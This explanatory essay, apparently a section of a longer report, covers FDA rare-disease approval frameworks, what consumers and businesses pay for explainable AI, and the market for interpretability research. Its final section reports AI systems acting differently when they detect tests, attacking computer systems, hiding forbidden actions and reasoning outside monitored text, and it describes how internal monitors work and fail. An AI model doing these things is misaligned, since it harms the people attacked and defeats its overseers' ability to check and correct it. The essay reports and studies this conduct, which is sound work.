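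After approval, the developer would have to keep collecting data on whether the benefit lasts, whether the editor has changed DNA in the wrong places, how treated children develop, and whether unexpected harms appear. A large trial would have addressed much the same questions before approval, so the pathway postpones part of the testing until the drug is on sale.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In February 2026, the FDA turned the article into draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The draft changed "pathway" to "framework", and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the agency was not creating a new standard. Developers must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works, but the first study in humans may also serve as the main evidence for approval.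 The draft focuses on gene editing and on drugs made from short strands of RNA or similar molecules.

A second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October and may matter more to companies. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* describes how a developer could cover many versions of a gene-editing drug in one application. The developer would define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide RNA. After approval, it could add a version for a new mutation as a manufacturing change, often without another clinical trial. It would still have to check each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits, because a new guide may direct the editor to different wrong sites.

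The FDA can treat two versions as nearly the same product only because researchers know what the guide does, what the editor does, and why correcting either mutation should restore the same enzyme. A company with two drugs whose mechanisms were unknown would have no comparable reason to apply the evidence for one to the other, even if they happened to produce similar results.

The FDA does not appear to have announced any approval under the framework by early December 2026. KJ's treatment remained an experimental drug given under expanded access. In *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas reported that the agency had approved 28 new drugs for rare diseases over the previous year, but this total covers every route to approval.

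### One trial plus mechanistic evidence

Most drugs have enough potential patients for at least one proper trial. Knowing the mechanism counts for less with these drugs, but it can still reduce the number of trials the FDA expects. Since 1997, US law has allowed the agency to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial with "confirmatory evidence" instead of the two trials it traditionally expected. That evidence can include biological data on how the drug works, trials in related diseases, and results from similar drugs.

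Makary and Prasad announced in February 2026 that a single main trial would become the default, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026). The FDA published draft guidance in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the confirmatory evidence must be strong enough to replace a second trial. The more indirect that evidence is, the more persuasive the single trial has to be.

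In the same draft, the FDA ties the statistical threshold for a trial to how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 10 work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Nine working drugs and about 2.25 useless ones (90 × 0.025) would pass, so a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of working drugs.

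| Drugs that work, out of 100 | Trials each drug must pass | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | one | 20% |
| 26 | one | 7% |
| 50 | one | 3% |
| 10 | two | 0.7% |

Good mechanistic evidence moves a drug into a group with better odds. The second row shows the result if it multiplied the odds by 2.6, the best-known estimate for genetic support. This is only a rough guide, because that estimate covers all of a drug's progress from phase I to launch. On these assumptions, genetic support would remove most of the false successes, but a second trial would remove far more. The calculation also assumes that the mechanism is right. If a company has persuaded the FDA with a wrong one, its drug still belongs in the first row.

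In 2017, the FDA relied on mechanistic data in a related way for ivacaftor (Kalydeco), Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug. The mutations that cause the disease impair a protein that lets chloride out of cells, and ivacaftor helps some faulty versions work better. Trials had shown that it helped patients with several of the mutations, but many others were too rare to test separately. Researchers put the rare versions into cells in a laboratory and measured how much the drug increased the flow of chloride. Largely because of these results, the FDA raised the number of mutations on the label from 10 to 33.

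The laboratory test was convincing because the FDA could compare it with the earlier trials in patients. The October 2026 draft on gene editing follows similar reasoning, since a developer must first show that some versions of its drug help patients.

### Weak evidence and wrong mechanisms

The main objection to the framework is that doctors can easily mistake a good spell, or the benefit of better care, for an effect of the drug. Sarepta's Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, illustrates the problem. Boys with the disease lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, because of a fault in one gene. Elevidys delivers instructions for a shortened version of the protein. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2023 because treated boys' muscles were making the shortened protein.

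Later that year, a trial of 125 boys missed its main goal. Over a year, scores on a 34-point movement scale rose by 2.6 points in the treated boys and 1.9 in those on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Young boys with Duchenne often gain skills for a while as they grow. Doctors who had seen only the treated group might have credited the drug with the whole improvement, and its plausible mechanism would have supported that conclusion.

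The cause of Duchenne is known, and the therapy reached its target. But the developer could not assume that the therapy would produce enough of the shortened protein to help patients at that stage of the disease. Aducanumab raised a similar doubt when it cleared plaque in a trial without slowing patients' decline.

Defenders of the framework can reply that it requires a well-understood natural history because, if untreated patients almost never improve, a large improvement soon after treatment is unlikely to be a coincidence. RAPS's *Experts discusses need to modernize evidentiary models in rare diseases* describes a paper that recommends wider use of causal inference, a set of methods for estimating a treatment's effect, even when researchers cannot assign patients at random. These methods work best when doctors have good records of untreated patients, which many rare diseases lack. Friends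 of Cancer Research's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports patient groups' concerns that the natural history requirement could shut out many rare diseases, and that treatments which only stop a disease from getting worse might not qualify.

Critics also worry that the FDA will use the framework where trials are possible. Prasad and Makary had said it would be open to common diseases with no good treatment. In a comment published in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe supported its use for one patient or a handful. But they noted that the draft's requirement to explain why a randomised trial is infeasible conflicts with public statements by FDA leaders. Tracy Beth Høeg, who then directed the agency's drug centre, had said the FDA would not limit the framework to ultra-rare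 diseases. The critics' concern seems justified, because the argument for accepting weaker evidence no longer holds when a company could recruit enough patients for a trial.

The legal basis was unclear at first. King & Spalding thought the FDA might need to revise several regulations through a formal process with public comment. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe had objected that the agency announced the policy in a medical journal, contrary to its own rules for issuing guidance. The FDA addressed much of this by opening the February draft to comment. Teresa Buracchio, who heads the FDA's neuroscience office, said the agency chose the word "framework" because it wanted to work within the current system (RAPS, 2026).

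Developers still can't be sure how reviewers will apply the plausible mechanism pathway. Makary and Prasad have left the FDA. BioSpace's *Post-Makary, New Rare Disease Framework Faces Fresh Uncertainty* reports that the agency has turned down several prominent applications that compared treated patients with past patients, even though its leaders had encouraged such comparisons. In October 2026 the FDA began work on another approach to rare diseases, the Rare Disease Framework Initiative.

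### When mechanism can replace a trial

The FDA lets companies use knowledge of a mechanism as a partial substitute for trials. This is most useful when the outcome is too rare to study in a group, takes too long to appear, or depends on a treatment made for one individual. KJ's case was both rare and individual. The PCSK9 antibodies are an example of a slow outcome, and the FDA approved them before their outcome trials had finished. An explanation was not enough by itself in any of these situations. The antibody makers had to show that LDL fell in patients, and under the new framework a developer must show that patients improved.

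The framework could let a developer earn money from this knowledge. King & Spalding note that a company supplying a drug to one patient under expanded access may charge only its direct costs. It could presumably charge a commercial price for an approved product. If it could also add new mutations without new trials, it might be able to serve patient groups otherwise too small to cover the cost of development.

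No buyer had paid for KJ's drug in this way. The US National Institutes of Health funded much of the work, and several companies contributed materials and services. Musunuru estimated that the treatment cost about as much as a liver transplant, which averages more than $800,000 in the United States. Under the framework, a company could try to recover such costs from insurers. Insurers would still have to decide whether the expected benefit justified the price.

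## What AI users and business buyers choose when explanations cost something

Drug buyers rarely get to choose between an explained and an unexplained version of the same treatment. Researchers can offer people that choice for AI in a survey, by describing products that differ in price and in how well they explain their answers. These surveys are better evidence of demand than polls that ask whether explanations are a good thing, because people can agree with that without giving anything up. Purchases are stronger evidence than either, and most of the available purchase data comes from businesses.

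### Experiments with AI assistants

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2022) used a choice-based conjoint analysis to study personal AI assistants. In this method, people choose repeatedly between made-up products with different features, and researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick a product. If price is one of the features, researchers can express the value of the others in money. For example, if an explanation raised the chance by 6 percentage points and each extra euro a month lowered it by 4, the explanation would be worth about €1.50 a month, because adding that much to the price would cancel out the gain.

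More than 1,000 people in Germany took part. They valued explainable AI, but even minor costs offset that value, and they cared little about energy efficiency. According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), consumer demand is unlikely to bring about explainable AI, and regulation is needed.

That conclusion may go too far. Research into how a model works is largely a fixed cost, which a developer can spread over all its customers. If 10 million subscribers each paid 50 cents more a month, the developer would collect €60 million a year. The bigger problem is that the developer could charge the same premium for a cheap explanation that merely sounded right. The respondents also made their choices before ChatGPT existed, so few of them could have used anything like today's assistants.

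A later survey in Japan produced a different ranking. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes how 833 adults chose between assistants that varied in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. Transparency had the largest effect, and people preferred assistants that explained their decisions even when those assistants performed somewhat worse. That is hard to reconcile with a comment by the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, who also called cost a strong factor and transparency a secondary concern for many consumers.

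### Accuracy or explanation

Getting an explanation can also mean accepting less accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems. The table combines the votes of both juries.

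| Use of AI | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | Almost no explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that a more accurate diagnosis saves lives and that few stroke patients ask how doctors made the diagnosis. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted people to be able to learn from a decision, and they thought explanations would help staff find and correct bias.

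The organisers chose accuracy levels to make the choice clear rather than to match real systems. Their three options also look dated, because a current language model can give a fluent explanation for any answer. A user seldom has to choose between an accurate system that gives no explanation and a less accurate one that explains its answers fully.

The findings of more recent health studies mostly match the jurors' views. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between hypothetical AI services. The AI's performance mattered most in 17 of 30 settings. More than a third of the experiments included explainability, but it mattered most in only one. In some of the studies that put a price on accuracy, people would pay between 8 and 26 US cents for each extra percentage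 point.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes an exception, research in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6% versus 20.6%). About 42% of them said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it made a decision. People who say this may still pick the more accurate system when they have to choose between accuracy and explainability.

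Such rankings also depend on the options that researchers show. Zhang and colleagues note that waiting time could look unimportant in an experiment where it ranges only from 0 to 30 minutes while accuracy ranges from 60% to 100%. Similarly, explanations will look valuable if participants choose between no explanation and a very clear one while the options differ little in accuracy or price.

### Job applicants and the employers who buy the software

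The jurors wanted at least some explanation when AI is used in hiring, and a much larger experiment supports them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two screening systems. The systems varied in who made the final decision and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied in whether applicants received an explanation, could appeal, could ask for a human from the start, or were protected by an independent bias audit.

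Applicants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it came with an explanation. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance by 28.5 points, and giving a human the final decision raised it by about as much. Applicants valued an explanation about equally whether the system made few errors or many. Wang and colleagues found the same for appeals, and conclude that people may want fair procedures for their own sake as well as to correct mistakes.

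However, job seekers, who have the strongest interest in an explanation, have no say in which hiring software employers buy. Employers bear only part of the harm from its errors. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their CVs do not match the job description exactly, yet more than 90% of those with a recruitment system used it to filter or rank applicants.

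The job seekers also did not have to pay for the system they preferred. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, shows how researchers can put real money at stake. Participants talked to four assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and only participants who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access, at that cost. A person who values an assistant at $5 has no reason to bid $3, because the bid does not change the price and a low bid could lose them a $4 subscription. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure what people would pay for a model that someone had explained.

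### What businesses pay for

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) analysed companies' purchases of AI models, using data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Three of the four researchers had ties to Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to AI models, but most of the data came from OpenRouter's public web pages.

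In 2025, open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. But they accounted for less than 30% of the tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Many customers paid roughly ten times as much for closed models because of something that benchmarks do not measure.

Any researcher can examine the internal computations of an open model, but outsiders can examine those of a closed model only if its developer lets them. Customers who paid extra for closed models were therefore unlikely to be paying for understanding. They may have found that the closed models did better on their own tasks, or trusted the companies behind them more.

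Surveys from 2026 are consistent with this. In July, 36% of the largest US companies were open to replacing a main AI platform within a year, according to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*. Morning Consult expected quality, security and compliance to determine whether they switched. That month, EY (2026) also reported that most of the senior leaders in its survey were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. EY advises companies on such decisions, so it has an interest in the result.

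For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Compliance may include explanations that a regulator demands. One interviewee said that explainability was mostly for the regulator, and a consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without it would not get approved.

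Some interviewees also wanted explanations because, they said, staff would not use a tool they couldn't understand. Some would give up a little accuracy for a model they could explain. But where regulators asked less, banks could do well without explanations. One interviewee had worked on an opaque credit-scoring model in Asia that grew a bank's credit card business by 40%. Another described the rules in the region as weak and rarely got questions about how a model worked. Twenty interviews, mostly with Europeans, can't show how common this is.

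### Where the law requires an explanation

In the United States, a drugmaker may state on a drug's label that nobody knows how the drug works. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down a loan application to give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Because Congress put this duty in the Act, regulators cannot remove it by withdrawing their guidance on AI.

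Regulation B requires a lender to give the factors it actually used as its reasons, not just reply that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official commentary, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

A lender can meet this duty by using a simple model. Evite and colleagues note that scorecards and decision trees remain common in regulated lending because auditors can follow them, even though they may predict less well than complex models. A lender whose model predicts less well pays for understanding by making more bad loans or turning away more good customers, and it does so in large part because of the law. This sacrifice is not always necessary, because some easily understood models have performed very well in finance.

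When the citizens' juries met, it was unclear whether EU data protection law included a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did. The case involved an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company that ran the check had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

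The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people for credit or jobs. Developers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output, and must tell those organisations how accurate the systems are. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

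None of these rules requires anyone to trace a model's internal computations. New York City's law on hiring software requires even less insight into the model. It mandates a bias audit, which compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and an auditor can do that from the results alone.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers have a financial interest in understanding AI, because they pay when a customer's model causes an unexpected loss. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, the standard policy wording that many American insurers use has also included optional exclusions for generative AI.

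People in the industry gave two main reasons. An executive at Mosaic, a specialist insurer, called the output of large language models too much of a black box. The other reason is that thousands of companies may rely on the same model, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Interpretability might help with the first problem by making losses easier to predict. It would help less with the second, because an insurer that fully understood the fault would still have to pay all the claims.

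Some insurers cover AI, and they rely on measured performance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla arranged a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. Armilla has to test the model to set the baseline, but it doesn't have to explain why performance later fell.

### Medical AI authorised on its results

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, according to *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026). One of them, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a doctor needing to interpret them. It recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in a year. As with a drug, the developer had to show how well it worked. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients,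 in which it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild damage and 90% of those without.

Many patients seem willing to accept an expert body's approval of an AI system they can't judge for themselves. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash and to choose between pairs of clinic visits in which an AI model would diagnose it. An AI that was better than a specialist raised the chance of choosing a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with one that was worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points. FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, each added 11.1 points. The experiment did not offer explanations, and all the visits cost the same.

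US law gives some developers a commercial reason to provide explanations. Since 2016, software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A developer that meets them avoids the delay of FDA review and can save a lot of money. But the developer can often give doctors what they need, the guidelines and patient data behind the advice, without studying the model's internal computations.

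Utah is now testing how far a record of good results can replace supervision. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

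Nolla Health can therefore earn more freedom for its system without explaining how it chooses a treatment. The record will be much better evidence about common mistakes than about rare ones. If none of the first 500 patients suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one patient in 170. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for drugs that can kill. An updated model could also make mistakes that the old one did not.

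### Plausible explanations and interpretability

A customer who pays extra for explanations may not be paying for interpretability. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared lists of the factors behind a decision with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision. People generally preferred the lists, but less strongly after a refusal, when an applicant might want to know that an extra €5,000 of income would have secured the loan.

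A lender can produce that explanation by changing the income on the application and running the model again. This is behavioural testing, not interpretability, but the explanation can still be accurate and useful to the applicant.

Other explanations are easier to get wrong. One finance professional interviewed by Evite and colleagues had made charts with SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each input contributed to a result. Business colleagues could not follow the charts, so the interviewee translated them into words by hand. Other people use language models for this, but the readable sentences these produce may not match what the original model did. A business that judges explanations by their clarity could prefer the less accurate one.

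If people such as the job seekers want an explanation partly because it shows respect, a polite and convincing one may satisfy them even if it is false. Buyers will not pay more for a good product that they can't tell from a bad one, so sellers have little reason to supply it. In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to set out this argument, which is now standard in economics. A developer that spent heavily on faithful explanations would compete with others that offered cheap, plausible ones.

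Interpretability research could expose false explanations, but buyers would have trouble judging that research too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network produced the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, want the field to develop shared standards for auditing its findings. If those standards worked, buyers could rely on an auditor's judgement, much as patients in the rash experiment relied on the FDA or the Mayo Clinic.

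Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects interpretability to become a commercial advantage in industries that have to explain their decisions. Lending is the obvious example, but for now lenders can satisfy the law by using simpler models or by testing how a model responds to different applications.

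## Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic: developers who pay to understand models

AI developers have been the most visible buyers of interpretability so far. When one of their models misbehaves, they need to know why, and they want to find the next problem before the public does. They also have access to closed models, which outsiders usually lack.

### Amodei's commercial forecast

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* forecasts that interpretability will bring a commercial advantage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to create that advantage for itself, and mentioned mortgage lending as a field where the law already excludes models that nobody can explain. He also argued that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can put limits on its mistakes, and a few mistakes could be very harmful.

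Researchers were a long way from meeting that need. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers had learned to separate this mixed activity into "features", patterns that each correspond to something a person can recognise. They had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

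The researchers could also trace a few chains of features. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". They found only a small number of these chains, mostly by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

To give an applicant the real reasons for a refusal, a lender would also need to be confident that the researchers had not missed a chain that affected the decision. Anthropic does not appear to have launched a product that gives such explanations. The forecast is less than two years old and may still come true, but so far the company has mainly used interpretability on its own models.

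### Checking Claude before release

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic's competitor Google DeepMind, describes one of those uses as an influence. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model often recognised safety tests as tests, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Researchers found internal patterns linked to this recognition and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, so the ordinary results had been too favourable.

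Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test, so a person could notice by reading its output, but other models may not write this down. For a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic trained Claude to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool detected awareness of being tested that the model had not written down.

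An autoencoder compresses data and is trained to reconstruct the original from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is text, so researchers can measure how much information the text preserves. A good reconstruction shows that the information is there, but a person reading the text could still misunderstand what the model is doing.

Anthropic gets better evidence for deciding whether to release a model. Its customers may get a safer model as a result, but not an explanation of any particular answer.

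### Goodfire's products and customers

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, sells interpretability tools and research. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, the company's first platform, launched in December 2024, lets developers look inside models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They can change how a model behaves without retraining it and check it for safety problems before deploying it.

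Longterm Wiki also reports that the amount of text the platform processed tripled every month after the launch, but a new product starts with almost no usage, and much of the early use of such tools is free or experimental. Revenue would be the best measure of what customers pay, but Goodfire is privately held and does not appear to have published it.

Goodfire says its partners include the Japanese internet company Rakuten, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biological research non-profit. Rakuten wanted to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents, and Goodfire's method did this by reading a model's internal activity instead of using a second model to check each message. Rakuten was buying a cheaper filter and could judge it by how many names and addresses it caught, without caring much whether anyone could explain the rest of the model.

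Scientists may want the explanation itself. Amodei points out in his essay that AI models now predict DNA and protein sequences well but give biologists little insight into the patterns behind the predictions. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute to look for those patterns in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire also worked with the start-up Prima Mente on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Researchers can test that clue in the laboratory, and it might lead to a simpler blood test. Customers like these have a reason besides the model's performance to pay for understanding, although they are probably a small part of the AI market.

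Goodfire's work with Ai2, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is closer to what a large developer needs. Developers often refine a model by training it to favour the better of two answers. This had improved the general abilities of Ai2's open model, Olmo, but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire developed a way to predict, before the full training run, which behaviours the training data would strengthen or suppress, and tested whether the method could trace the known problem to its source.

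A developer that finds the bad examples before training can remove them and avoid paying to train the model twice. It needs to know which data cause which behaviour, but it doesn't need to explain most of the steps in between.

### OpenAI's takeover talks

Goodfire has received far more money from investors than from its known customers. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in 2025. Anthropic also took part, in what Longterm Wiki describes as its first direct investment in another company. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

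Later that year OpenAI considered buying all of Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Over the summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. As with terfenadine, a serious effort to find the cause came after the harm. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during this period.

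It is hard to infer the value of interpretability from the price. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. AI companies often buy start-ups to hire their staff, and this purchase would also have taken a useful supplier away from competitors, including Anthropic. OpenAI might have been willing to pay a lot for either reason, even if Goodfire had few paying customers.

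The $5 billion sale did not happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts the report that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it did not sell. Its owners may have expected a higher price later, or they may have thought an independent company could do more good by working with many developers.

| Source of money | Amount | What the money was for |
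|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's 2025 funding round | $50 million | Shares in the company |
| Goodfire's February 2026 funding round | $150 million | Shares in the company |
| OpenAI's possible takeover | Over $5 billion, never paid | Staff, technology and control of the company |
| OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire | No public figure | Examining OpenAI's models |
| Goodfire's sales to other customers | No public figure | Tools and research |

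Only the last two rows could be payments from someone who planned to use interpretability, and neither amount is public. The first two are bets that such payments will come. Biotechnology investors make similar bets when they buy into a company before its drug has helped a patient.

### The agreement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would examine the inner workings of its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which also assess AI models. Goodfire's researchers will work within OpenAI and use their own platform for this work. Their main job is to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and help with alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends.

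OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for the findings, which they will use to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

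Goodfire's role differs from an outside auditor's. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, wrote in a post on X, which NPR reported, that embedded auditing fails in its aims if the company hires the auditors for a specific job. Korbak and other critics wanted the "employee-like" access that Altman had promised in September, after news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

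Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a different arrangement with OpenAI, one aimed at the public. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the laboratory nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and workspace. Transluce controls what goes into its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask for redactions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

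Neither OpenAI nor Goodfire appears to have said whether either is paying the other. If OpenAI is paying, the arrangement is weaker as an independent check but better evidence of demand, since a developer would be buying research for its own engineers to use. OpenAI may also have other reasons to take part. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and it was under pressure to show that it had responded to the breaches.

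Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now improving a rival's models. Anthropic may not object, because Amodei had called on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability. A specialist supplier can spread the cost of building its tools across several developers, each of which might struggle to justify the whole cost alone.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had worked mainly towards fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts produce a model's behaviour. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved much of its effort to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

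One reason was that reading a model's output is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers have to look inside the model or accept that they will miss more signs of trouble.

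Another reason was the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what information led a model to act as it did. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into investigating such incidents and explaining the results publicly.

The team had also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while translating internal activity into text was proving more practical. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools and runs them while customers use its models. But Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence. In 2025 Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the company is still well short of it.

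Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. They also wanted problems where they could measure progress by experiment. A team that tries to explain a whole model may work for years without clear signs of progress.

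### Why an internal monitor can be cheap

The simplest internal monitor, a probe, shows why developers might pay for these tools even if they don't want a full explanation. Researchers record the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless conversations, then find a set of weights that separates the two groups. When the model is in use, the probe multiplies the model's internal activity by those weights, adds up the results, and sets off an alarm if the total is high.

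Suppose the probe reads the 10,000 numbers that the model uses to represent each token of text. It needs about 20,000 arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number. A separate monitoring model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) would need about 20 billion operations per token, a million times as many. The probe needs far fewer because it uses numbers the main model has already computed.

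The actual saving is much smaller, because a developer still has to run a more thorough check on whatever the probe flags. In January 2026 Anthropic described a filter for dangerous requests that combined probes with ordinary classifiers. It used about one-fortieth as much computing as a simpler design, partly because it sent only suspicious conversations to the stage that uses more computing. Google DeepMind has also put probes into public versions of Gemini.

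Rare misbehaviour makes it hard to rely on any monitor alone. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 10 million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful conversations.

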